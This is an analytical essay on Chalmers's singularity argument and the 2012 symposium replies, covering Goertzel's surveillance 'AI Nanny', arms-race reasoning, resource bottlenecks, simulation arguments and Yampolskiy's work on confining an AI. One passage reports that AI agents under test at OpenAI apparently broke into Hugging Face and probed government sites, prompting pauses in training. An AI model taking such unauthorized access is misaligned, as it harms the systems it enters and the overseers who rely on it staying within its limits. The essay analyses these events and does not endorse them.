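In his contribution to the symposium, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) proposed creating a defeater on purpose. People would build a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers, which would prevent a singularity either forever or until people understood how to bring about a good one. Goertzel presented this as one plausible way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might arise.

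*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes the system in more detail. The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, not altering those goals, not rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny would be AI+ but not AI++, so the proposal depends on Chalmers's first two premises being true, while the Nanny would act against the third.

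Goertzel argued for a Nanny on the grounds that nobody can halt technology, small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and governments are too slow to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably kept good goals while making itself vastly more intelligent.

Chalmers objected that a Nanny should be compared with an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, which is certainly easier to build. By the time the Nanny is ready, someone will probably have built an ordinary system at the next level of intelligence, and the Nanny will be obsolete.

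When asked how the Nanny would spot a rival smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. He said it would stop the rival project long before that project succeeded. This works once the Nanny is in place, but Chalmers objected that the Nanny would arrive too late. Suppose that ordinary systems advance one level every two years, and that turning one into a Nanny takes three years. The Nanny project then has to start more than one level ahead of everybody else. Chalmers thought that a worldwide effort with far more resources than any competitor might manage this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate so closely. He warned that one breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

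The way AI has developed also weakens Goertzel's estimate of the difficulty. He admitted that the conversion would be harder if the designers of the first advanced AI poorly understood how it worked, as they might with a close copy of a brain, but he expected a system with explicitly written goals. Today's systems learn from training, and nobody can read their goals from their connections. According to Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence, so it might not save any time.

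### Rivalry between states

Goertzel thought that a Nanny would require either close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on the rest. He was pessimistic about a voluntary halt. If the United States stopped developing AI, he wrote, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

Chalmers had heard the same reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Someone asked whether the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since this would only make a foreign power more likely to develop them first. The government would see an American AI+ as risky but a Chinese one as far riskier. Chalmers concluded that one might expect an arms race once the consequences became clear.

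Whether rivals can stop depends on what they most prefer. Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 10, building the system at 6 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other builds at 0. Each does better to hold back if it is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one. But if being the only state with the system is worth 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is better whatever the other does and trust no longer helps. The West Point argument rests on fear of being second, which fits either case, so better information about a rival's intentions might remove that fear without removing the temptation to be first.

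### The pauses of 2026

Several developers temporarily held back in 2026, which gives some evidence of how strong the motives to stop are. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing apparently broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

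People in the industry were also asking for restraint. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinate the speed of progress across the industry, and have countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

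The companies made these decisions because they feared the systems they were building, which is the kind of motive Chalmers had in mind. But the decisions set conditions for continuing, and none of the companies renounced more intelligent AI. Rivalry also limited what they would promise, so the West Point argument applies to companies too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

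Nobody with the power to stop everyone else tried to. According to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), the US president rejected calls to slow down. He and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that month covering internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China did agree to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which might eventually build the trust needed to cooperate in a stag hunt.

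The evidence since October shows no sign of a halt at Anthropic. METR found a roughly doubled pace in a year that included the August pause. Anthropic's redactions from METR's study may slow its competitors, but not Anthropic itself.

### When a delay becomes a defeater

A pause keeps a capacity unused while it lasts, so in a weak sense every pause is a defeater. If that were enough to excuse a missed deadline, a two-week halt in one laboratory could protect Chalmers's argument from any evidence. A fairer rule is that a delay counts as a defeater only if the deadline would have been met without it. Suppose that "soon after" means thirty years and that governments impose a ten-year halt:

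| Years of work needed | Years until arrival, with the halt | What follows for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | It is true, and needs no excuse |
| 25 | 35 | The halt is a defeater |
| 40 | 50 | It is false, and the halt is no excuse |

Nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without a halt, so the answer is clear only when the halt is very long or very short. The two-week pause at OpenAI, for example, is about 0.1 per cent of thirty years.

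Goertzel's 200-year Nanny is a clear defeater of the amplification premise, which allows only decades between AI+ and superintelligence. It need not make the conclusion false, because there Chalmers allows a few centuries. If AI+ arrived by 2050 and the Nanny's control ended in 2250, superintelligence could still follow within that time. Only a permanent Nanny would prevent it.

Short pauses could also add up. A hundredfold rise over 49 generations takes about 25 years at six months each. If developers spent two weeks after each generation checking that the new system was safe, they would add less than two years. Six-month checks would double the total to 49 years, and two-year checks would raise it to more than 120. The rise would then take longer than the decades Chalmers allows, even though no one had decided to abandon it.

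## Situational defeaters: disasters and limited resources

Situational defeaters are disasters or resource limitations that could prevent a machine from building its successor even if it is motivated to. For example, a war may have destroyed the chip factories, or nobody may be able to supply the electricity. These defeaters could arise at any stage on the way to AI++.

### Energy and money

Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop because a resource, such as energy, runs short. Bacteria in a dish, for example, keep doubling only until they have eaten the sugar. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems will likely find further ways to exploit energy. He says something similar applies to money and other social resources.

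He gives no figures, and the answer depends on how fast power demand rises with each generation. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Suppose the first AI+ needs one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each generation needs 10 per cent more than the last, demand reaches about 107 gigawatts after 49 generations, or 3 per cent of the world's supply. If demand doubles each generation instead, it exceeds the whole supply after 12.

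An AI+ could design better power stations, but people or robots would still need years to build them. Money is less of a problem while each system does valuable work, since investors will fund a successor they expect to earn more than it costs. They might stop if costs rose faster than earnings.

### Shortage or missing ability?

Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that there is a "blurry line" between circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity, and that resource limitations might fall on either side. A pianist without a piano still has the capacity to play, but it is harder to say whether a machine without the chips to build its next design still has the capacity to create it.

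Ignoring resources altogether would make it too easy to count as having a capacity. Marcus Hutter has written down the equations for AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully implement. If a lack of computing power never counted against a capacity, Hutter would already have the capacity to create a superintelligence, and only his circumstances would prevent him from doing so.

But not every shortage is a missing capacity. If a laboratory loses its chips in a fire the day before a training run, its researchers still know how to build the system.

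A workable rule is to ask whether the supply failed or the requirement outgrew it:

| Resource | The supply failed | The requirement outgrew the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | An earthquake destroys the factories that were about to deliver them | The next system needs more chips than all factories could make in a century |
| Electricity | A war wrecks the grid | The next system needs more power than the world generates |
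| Money | A financial crash bankrupts the project | The design is sound but costs fifty times the world's yearly output |
| **Verdict** | **Defeater** | **Missing capacity** |

By this rule, some limits that look like bad luck are not defeaters. Thorstad gives the examples of transistors approaching the size of atoms and chips overheating. Both belong in the right-hand column, because nothing has gone wrong with the supply.

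Whether a resource shortage counts as a defeater or as a lack of capacity matters to the argument. Suppose that AI<sub>6</sub> is still far short of superintelligence and designs a successor that nobody can power. If the lack of power is a defeater, the amplification premise is unaffected, because it only covers what will happen absent defeaters. The conclusion is also unaffected, but it is less informative about the future. If the lack of power means that AI<sub>6</sub> lacks the capacity to create its successor, the proportionality thesis fails at that step and the amplification premise is false.

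The verdict makes no difference to a forecast, since there is no AI++ in either case, but it does affect whether anything could refute Chalmers. Suppose that every 10 per cent gain in intelligence takes twice as much computing power as the one before. A defender can say that the machines would keep improving if they had more chips, and a critic can say that, on a fixed number of chips, the gains shrink as they do in McDermott's series. Both are describing the same facts. If we always accepted the defender's description, diminishing returns could never count against the argument, because some quantity of chips would almost always have made up for them. Under the rule, the critic's description is the right one here, because the computing power needed for each gain rose.

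### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If machines multiply the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well thinking can replace computing. Economists measure this with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, firms that minimise costs will use about σ per cent more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for scarce computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and scarce computing limits progress however much thinking is added.

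The table shows how much total research effort rises when thinking increases and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two inputs matter equally at the start.

| σ | Ten times as much thinking | A thousand times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

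Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They based the estimate on how much each company increased its computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

They then changed one assumption. As models grow, researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so progress may depend on how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can run. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to pay, while the cost of a single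 near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and neither estimate is solid. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated computing prices differently.

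Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that if a company can draw reliable conclusions from tests a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. An AI that was better than people at extrapolating from small tests would ease the bottleneck. The data can't show whether this will happen, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to the research before 2025.

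Other work assumes a value for σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, sets σ to 1. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort about 126-fold.

Computing power also limits how many machine researchers a company can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this limit for a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Its research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many kinds of task the AI can do, because automating more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly. The company can raise the limit only by getting more work out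 of each chip.

In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI both learns new research tasks and becomes more efficient fast enough. The threshold for each is 1. On the baseline figures, learning new tasks is well above it at 3.45, but efficiency is just above it at 1.07. In simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of it would stop the process.

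Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though it sets the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, while Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible when σ is below 1. The two results are compatible because the scarce input in Tadepalli's model is people, whose tasks AI gradually takes over, while in Whitfill and Wu's model it is experiments, and thinking never replaces them.

These calculations all assume a fixed number of chips, but Chalmers allows decades, during which factories would normally keep making more. If *r* is 1.2, the central estimate, and algorithmic efficiency first doubles in one year, machines that do all the research raise it a hundredfold in about five years. If a shortage of computing power keeps research effort constant, the same rise takes about 58 years. If effort can double every three years as new chips arrive, it takes about 12. The bottleneck would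 prevent an explosion from happening within months, but whether it would delay one past Chalmers's time limit depends largely on how fast the supply of computing power grows.

### Chips, memory and electricity

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output. A company can't respond quickly to such a shortage because a new memory factory takes years to build.

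Electricity is scarcer locally than globally. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. But the largest new sites need hundreds of megawatts or more in one place, and obtaining grid connections, transformers and power stations can take longer than building the data centre.

These delays are temporary, and one wait of a few years fits easily within Chalmers's timescale of decades, but repeated waits might not. If each of 49 generations needed a new data centre and a two-year wait for power, the waiting alone would take 98 years. If only one generation in ten needed new hardware and the others improved through better software, the waiting would take about ten years. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour and good data, alongside computing, as possible bottlenecks in AI research, so relieving one shortage may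 just leave research held up by another.

### Disasters

Chalmers says he cannot rule out a global war or a nanotechnology accident that stops technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives. His example of such an accident is "gray goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything around them. He also cannot rule out a disaster caused by artificial systems themselves.

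A disaster is a defeater only if it stops whoever is designing the next system. Before there is AI+, the designers are mostly people, so a pandemic that killed everyone would end the process. Once machines can do the design work, make chips and run power stations without human help, the same pandemic would not be a defeater, because the explosion could continue.

In one of Chalmers's scenarios, the explosion itself leads to the disaster. He imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ that its designers built to value mainly destroying the planet, and secondly creating more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds.

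### Prinz on simulated worlds

Jesse Prinz argued in the symposium that Chalmers's reasoning leads to a disaster of a stranger kind. If the reasoning is right, Prinz wrote, the singularity already exists, and in that case we are doomed. Chalmers summarizes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. If a singularity is likely, there will be superintelligent beings, and they will create many simulated beings like us.
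2. There will then be many more simulated beings than unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated.
3. Our creators are therefore superintelligent, and a singularity has already happened in their world.
4. They will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.
5. So a catastrophe, one of Chalmers's own defeaters, will probably prevent our singularity.

The simulation part comes from Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), which argues that at least one of three claims is true: our species is very likely to go extinct before reaching a technologically mature "posthuman" stage; posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

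A likely singularity makes early extinction less likely, but gives little reason to reject the second possibility, since superintelligent beings might not care to simulate their ancestors. Bostrom is less confident that we live in a simulation than Prinz's argument requires. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that he puts the probability at around 20 per cent.

Chalmers could not dismiss the premise as absurd. In 2012 he said that he was not unsympathetic to Bostrom's argument, and he later argued in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that we cannot rule out that we are simulated. Instead, he attacked the step about our destruction. He argued that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them running, and collect statistics at the end, so the great majority of simulations would be unobserved.

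Whether the creators watch a simulated world matters because watching lets information out of it, and a superintelligence inside could use that information to influence them. If nobody is watching, and the creators have other precautions against leaks, a simulated AI++ poses little danger. Suppose the creators watch one simulation in a thousand and shut down only those. A simulated civilization would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of being shut down out of fear.

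Chalmers concluded that, if so, our future is not under threat. That goes too far. The reply removes one motive for destroying us, but creators who collect their statistics at the end may then delete the simulation, perhaps on the night before we build AI++ and without ever having noticed us. Schwitzgebel (2024) similarly argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that simulated beings have excellent reason to doubt that there will be a tomorrow, because their existence depends on powerful entities whose kindness they have little reason to expect.

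Chalmers had considered something close to Prinz's scenario in a 2010 footnote to his discussion of how to keep early AI safely inside a virtual world. He suggested that a virtual world's creators might decide what to do with it when its inhabitants begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves, and that we might be near that point. But he thought that if we are simulated, we are more likely to be in one of billions of simulations running unattended.

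In the same discussion, Chalmers thought that switching off simulated conscious beings would be a form of genocide, but saw nothing to stop their creators from slowing the simulation down. If the whole simulated world slowed equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing, and the explosion would take just as long by their own clocks.

Chalmers also pointed out that machines in a virtual world can never have more speed or capacity than the computer that runs it. If we are simulated, our own explosion could stop at a resource limit that none of our physicists could detect. This case is hard to classify. Under the rule for shortages, our machines would lack the capacity because no supply failed, even though the limit comes from the resources of whoever runs the simulation.

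### Ordinary catastrophes

Prinz also gave a simpler reason for doubt that doesn't depend on simulations. We may destroy ourselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before we reach a singularity.

Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. He can accept the point because a catastrophe of this kind fits his definition of a defeater. People who could have built AI++ would die before doing so, which would not show that they or their machines lacked the capacity. To refute a premise, Prinz would have to show that the machines would have stopped improving even without the catastrophe.

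Accepting the point weakens Chalmers's argument as a forecast, though. His limit of centuries makes the equivalence premise easier to defend, but it also allows more time for disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends technological progress is 0.1 per cent a year, civilization has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 years without one. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, civilization has only about a 5 per cent chance, and superintelligence would probably never arrive even if all three premises were true. A faster route to AI++ would leave less time for such a catastrophe, though haste could make one more likely.

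## The 2012 symposium as a whole

Prinz's article was one of the symposium's 26 responses to Chalmers. Many of the others object to a particular premise. A few argue for his conclusion in a different way or call it unimportant, and more than half are mainly about something other than whether there will be a singularity.

Awret recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the symposium at one of the Tucson conference's "end of consciousness" parties. Awret invited some responses and other authors submitted theirs. The responses filled two issues in 2012, thirteen in the first, early in the year, and thirteen in the second, which also included Chalmers's reply. In 2016 the journal's publisher reprinted the collection as a book, which Awret edited.

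Reviewers disagreed about the book. Stephen Cave, in *AI vs IQ*, wrote that the quasi-religious awe around the singularity had once made him a sceptic, but that there was good reason to take the idea seriously, as Chalmers does. The reviewer in *Reading List* (2017) dismissed most of the philosophers' chapters as word games, arguing that experiment can settle whether there will be a singularity. But the only such experiment is to build the machines, and preparing for the result requires reasoning about it beforehand.

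### Who wrote and where they stood

The 26 articles had 28 authors. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. Cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology supplied one each, and two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute made up the rest. The titles give an idea of the range. The physicist, Frank Tipler (2012), called his article *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, and the psychiatrist, Chris Nunn, called his *More splodge than singularity?*

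Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to the singularity. He counted about four firm believers, eleven sympathisers, three mild sceptics (who played the idea down without quite denying it) and seven firm sceptics. These add up to 25 because he did not classify Richard Brown's article on consciousness.

| Author | Field | Stance | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | AI | Firm believer | What an explosion would be like |
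| Ray Kurzweil | AI | Firm believer | Consciousness |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | AI | Firm believer | The conclusion, from his own research |
| Frank Tipler | Physics | Firm believer | The conclusion, from cosmology |
| Susan Blackmore | Psychology | Sympathetic | Personal identity |
| Damien Broderick | Writer | Sympathetic | Science fiction |
| Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider | Philosophy | Sympathetic | Personal identity |
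| Barry Dainton | Philosophy | Sympathetic | Personal identity and simulated worlds |
| Ben Goertzel | AI | Sympathetic | Defeaters: the AI Nanny |
| Pamela McCorduck | Writer | Sympathetic | Structural obstacles |
| Murray Shanahan | AI | Sympathetic | The outlook of superintelligent beings |
| Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom | Singularity Institute; philosophy | Sympathetic | Equivalence premise: luck in evolution |
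| Eric Steinhart | Philosophy | Sympathetic | Theology |
| Burton Voorhees | Mathematics | Sympathetic | Kinds of intelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI | Sympathetic | Confining an AI |
| Daniel Dennett | Philosophy | Mild sceptic | Consciousness |
| Robin Hanson | Economics | Mild sceptic | Contracts with machines; weakness of the conclusion |
| Jesse Prinz | Philosophy | Mild sceptic | Defeaters: catastrophe |
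| Igor Aleksander | AI | Firm sceptic | Equivalence and extension premises: self-knowledge |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Philosophy | Firm sceptic | Amplification premise: computability |
| Susan Greenfield | Neuroscience | Firm sceptic | Equivalence premise: understanding |
| Francis Heylighen | Cybernetics | Firm sceptic | Equivalence premise: the body |
| Drew McDermott | AI | Firm sceptic | Extension and amplification premises: limits to improvement |
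| Chris Nunn | Psychiatry | Firm sceptic | Equivalence premise: culture |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | Cultural studies | Firm sceptic | Equivalence premise: complexity |
| Richard Brown | Philosophy | Not counted | Consciousness |

Of the eight AI researchers who contributed, three were firm believers, three were sympathetic and two were firm sceptics. None of the philosophers was a firm believer. These counts are weak evidence of opinion in any field, because the contributors were people whom Awret had invited or who cared enough to write.

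Some of the labels are also misleading. According to Awret, Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's premises, and he counts as a mild sceptic only because he thought the argument added little. Hutter counts as a firm believer, but Hanson noted in his blog post *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter wasn't sure a system could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster. Speed alone doesn't count as intelligence on Chalmers's definitions, so Hutter was less sure of the conclusion than Hanson.

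Only three of the seven firm sceptics (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) engaged Chalmers's arguments in detail. Six of the seven, all but McDermott, doubted that people would build human-level AI. That premise was a natural target in 2012, when human-level AI seemed remote, but progress in AI has since supported it more than any of the argument's other premises.

No one focused on the proportionality thesis, although two sceptics came close to it. Awret reports that Aleksander thought gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. Besides his point about shrinking gains, McDermott argued that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably and in jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. Neither examined in depth how design ability depends on intelligence.

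### Tipler's argument from physics

Tipler ignored Chalmers's premises and tried to derive the singularity from the laws of physics. Chalmers summarizes the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate completely. This would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that physical processes never destroy information.
2. So the universe must eventually collapse.
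3. Collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy (roughly, disorder) to fall, unless the universe has no event horizons, meaning boundaries that signals cannot cross back over.
4. Removing the horizons takes an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", which squeeze the universe in a particular way, and no unintelligent process could produce the whole series.
5. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end, so artificial intelligence must do it.

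Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but expected most physicists to question several of its claims, including the first two steps. He also found two gaps at the end of the argument. Intelligent life that is neither carbon-based nor artificial could fill the same role, and the argument does not show that the role needs more than human-level intelligence. If the physics were right, the laws of nature would require some kind of non-carbon intelligence, which would still be remarkable, but they would not require an intelligence explosion.

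Tipler's cosmological argument also doesn't support Chalmers's limit of centuries, or Tipler's own prediction of human-level AI by 2030. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Horgan (2024) asked Tipler about recent progress in AI. Tipler said that superhuman AI is necessary "in the far future", because human bodies cannot exist in a universe smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Machines built billions of years from now would satisfy that requirement.

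The first step is the weakest. Many physicists think that the information in a black hole escapes as it evaporates, in which case endless expansion violates no physical law and the rest of the argument does not follow. Observations also count against the theory. Tipler expected the universe's expansion or contraction to speed up only during the final collapse, but astronomers discovered in the 1990s that the present expansion is speeding up. He told Horgan that this was the worst mistake of his life, and now holds that future life will learn to control the acceleration.

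### Schmidhuber's claim that the work is under way

Schmidhuber also bypassed the premises. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, he urged the other authors to drop the well-worn topics of the last millennium and look at recent results, above all his own Gödel machines. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he thought it highly probable that, within the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. His main reason was that some of his group's work "seems to be almost there".

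Schmidhuber had a theory of a self-improving machine, the Gödel machine, but not a working example, which would have been better evidence than any philosophical argument. Chalmers replied that experience suggests caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks. He asked for evidence that a Gödel machine powerful enough to start an intelligence explosion would be practical within the next century.

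Programs that improve their own code now exist, which supports part of Schmidhuber's prediction. But the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests, not proofs, so it isn't evidence that his method would work.

### Hanson's complaint that the conclusion is too weak

Hanson thought Chalmers was right, but only about something people should have expected anyway. IQ scores and culture are already improving, and in his view these trends would reach AI++ if they continued.

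Chalmers replied that, at the present rate, IQ scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++. Even 90 points may be too high an estimate, because scores in Norway and Denmark stopped rising in the 1990s and then fell.

Hanson argued mainly that a civilization's total capacity matters more than any individual's intelligence, because that capacity is what cures diseases and ends poverty. He also expected it to grow much faster. By his figures, the number of human foragers doubled about every 100,000 years, the number of farmers about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each era grew roughly 70 to 100 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every two or three months, and he thought it could begin within a century or so.

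Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up. That is a little unfair, since Hanson had extrapolated from the earlier jumps, but two jumps are weak evidence for a third. The extrapolation also does not identify what would cause the next one, though the obvious candidate is machines that do the work of human minds. If that is the cause, Hanson's forecast depends on Chalmers's first premise, and his trend does not independently support the same conclusion.

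Even at the present rate of doubling every 15 years, the economy would grow about a millionfold in 300 years. But economic output is a poor measure of intelligence. People today produce many times as much as their great-grandparents did, mainly because they have better machines and more knowledge.

### Whether other dangers matter more

Dennett and McDermott both thought people should not spend much time on the singularity because other dangers are more pressing. Dennett named our dependence on the internet, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war.

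Chalmers answered that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. He wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but argued that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of it.

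The reply works because Chalmers asks for little. It would not justify moving a large share of the world's scientists from climate research to AI, because that would require comparing how much good they could do in each field. Neither Dennett's point nor McDermott's gives a reason to think that a premise is false. If McDermott's nuclear war happened, it would be a situational defeater.

### What an explosion would be like

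Several authors assumed an explosion would happen and asked what would follow. Their answers could not affect the three premises, which concern only whether more intelligent machines will come.

Hutter asked whether anyone would notice the explosion. Awret reports that Hutter imagined a society of superintelligent systems in a virtual world, and suggested that entering it might be like falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. Outsiders might miss the explosion too, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice, because some processes would not speed up and could serve as a comparison, and because better algorithms would make a difference in quality as well as speed.

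Voorhees distinguished cognitive from sensory intelligence and explored what machines with much better senses might be like. Shanahan suggested that superintelligent beings might pass beyond reflection to a state in which philosophical problems no longer trouble them. Chalmers remarked that these beings seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan found most attractive, and added that, by the same reasoning, AI++ would certainly be dualists.

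The contributors also disagreed about whether superintelligent AIs would treat us well. Cave sorts them into followers of Kant, who link intelligence to good values, and a majority who follow Hume in thinking that a system of any intelligence can have any values. Tipler, who sided with Kant, argued in 2012 that science has a built-in ethical system that would stop AIs from destroying humanity even if they wanted to. In 2024 he told Horgan that they could exterminate us if they wished, but that he wasn't worried because they would know how to resurrect us later.

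Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI so that it can't escape or influence the outside world. He traced the problem to the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 work on programs that leak data, and concluded that people should never release such an AI. Chalmers disagreed, arguing that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, so it would be better if the first one were benign.

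Hanson preferred contracts to confinement. He compared the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old depend on the young to keep their promises. He proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve their values. In an earlier blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he had recommended that humans and machines keep the peace with each other through the same institutions each group uses internally.

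Chalmers saw two difficulties. Humans may have too little to offer machines that are far more powerful, and the machines may have no reason to respect human law. Savings could help with the first, since a century of interest can make them grow a great deal, but not with the second, because they are worth something only while the machines respect ownership. Hanson expected machines to uphold old contracts for fear that breaking them would undermine their own. This is plausible if machines also rely on human courts, but much less so if they can enforce their own agreements and leave humans out.

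### Consciousness and personal identity

Chalmers defines intelligence only in terms of behaviour, so his argument does not depend on whether a machine that designs a better machine is conscious, or whether it is the same person as someone whose brain was copied to make it. The symposium essays on consciousness and personal identity therefore do not affect the argument's premises.

Kurzweil largely agreed with Chalmers about consciousness. He accepted that there is a hard problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all, and thought that machines that appear conscious would almost certainly be conscious.

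Dennett saw a tension between those two views. Chalmers had argued that if surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, the person would almost certainly stay conscious. Dennett thought this should lead Chalmers to give up the idea that consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical ones. Chalmers answered that the argument shows only that any gap between physics and experience is as large for chips as for brains. Dennett also offered seven speculative explanations of why Chalmers resisted this conclusion, including faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers replied that they could hardly explain why people as different as Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker seemed to share his view.

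Brown discussed zombies, which philosophers define as exact physical duplicates of conscious beings, but without experiences. He argued that if only biological brains are conscious, a perfect simulation of our world would contain zombies. Chalmers objected that a simulated brain is made of silicon, so it duplicates what a brain does but not its physical makeup.

Three articles discussed whether a person could survive uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Corabi and Schneider were doubtful, partly because an upload could vanish in Australia and appear in the United States without passing through the places in between. Chalmers offered a counterexample: Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven and could have done so instantly, by decree. Dainton thought that a person would survive if the brain were replaced gradually and the stream of consciousness continued,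 but not if engineers destroyed the brain and rebuilt it elsewhere. Blackmore held that nobody survives even from one moment to the next, and found this liberating.

These questions could still influence what people do. Enhancing emulated brains by trial and error, for example, would mean discarding damaged copies. If the copies were conscious, this would harm people, and governments might forbid it. Such a ban would be a motivational defeater for one route to AI+.
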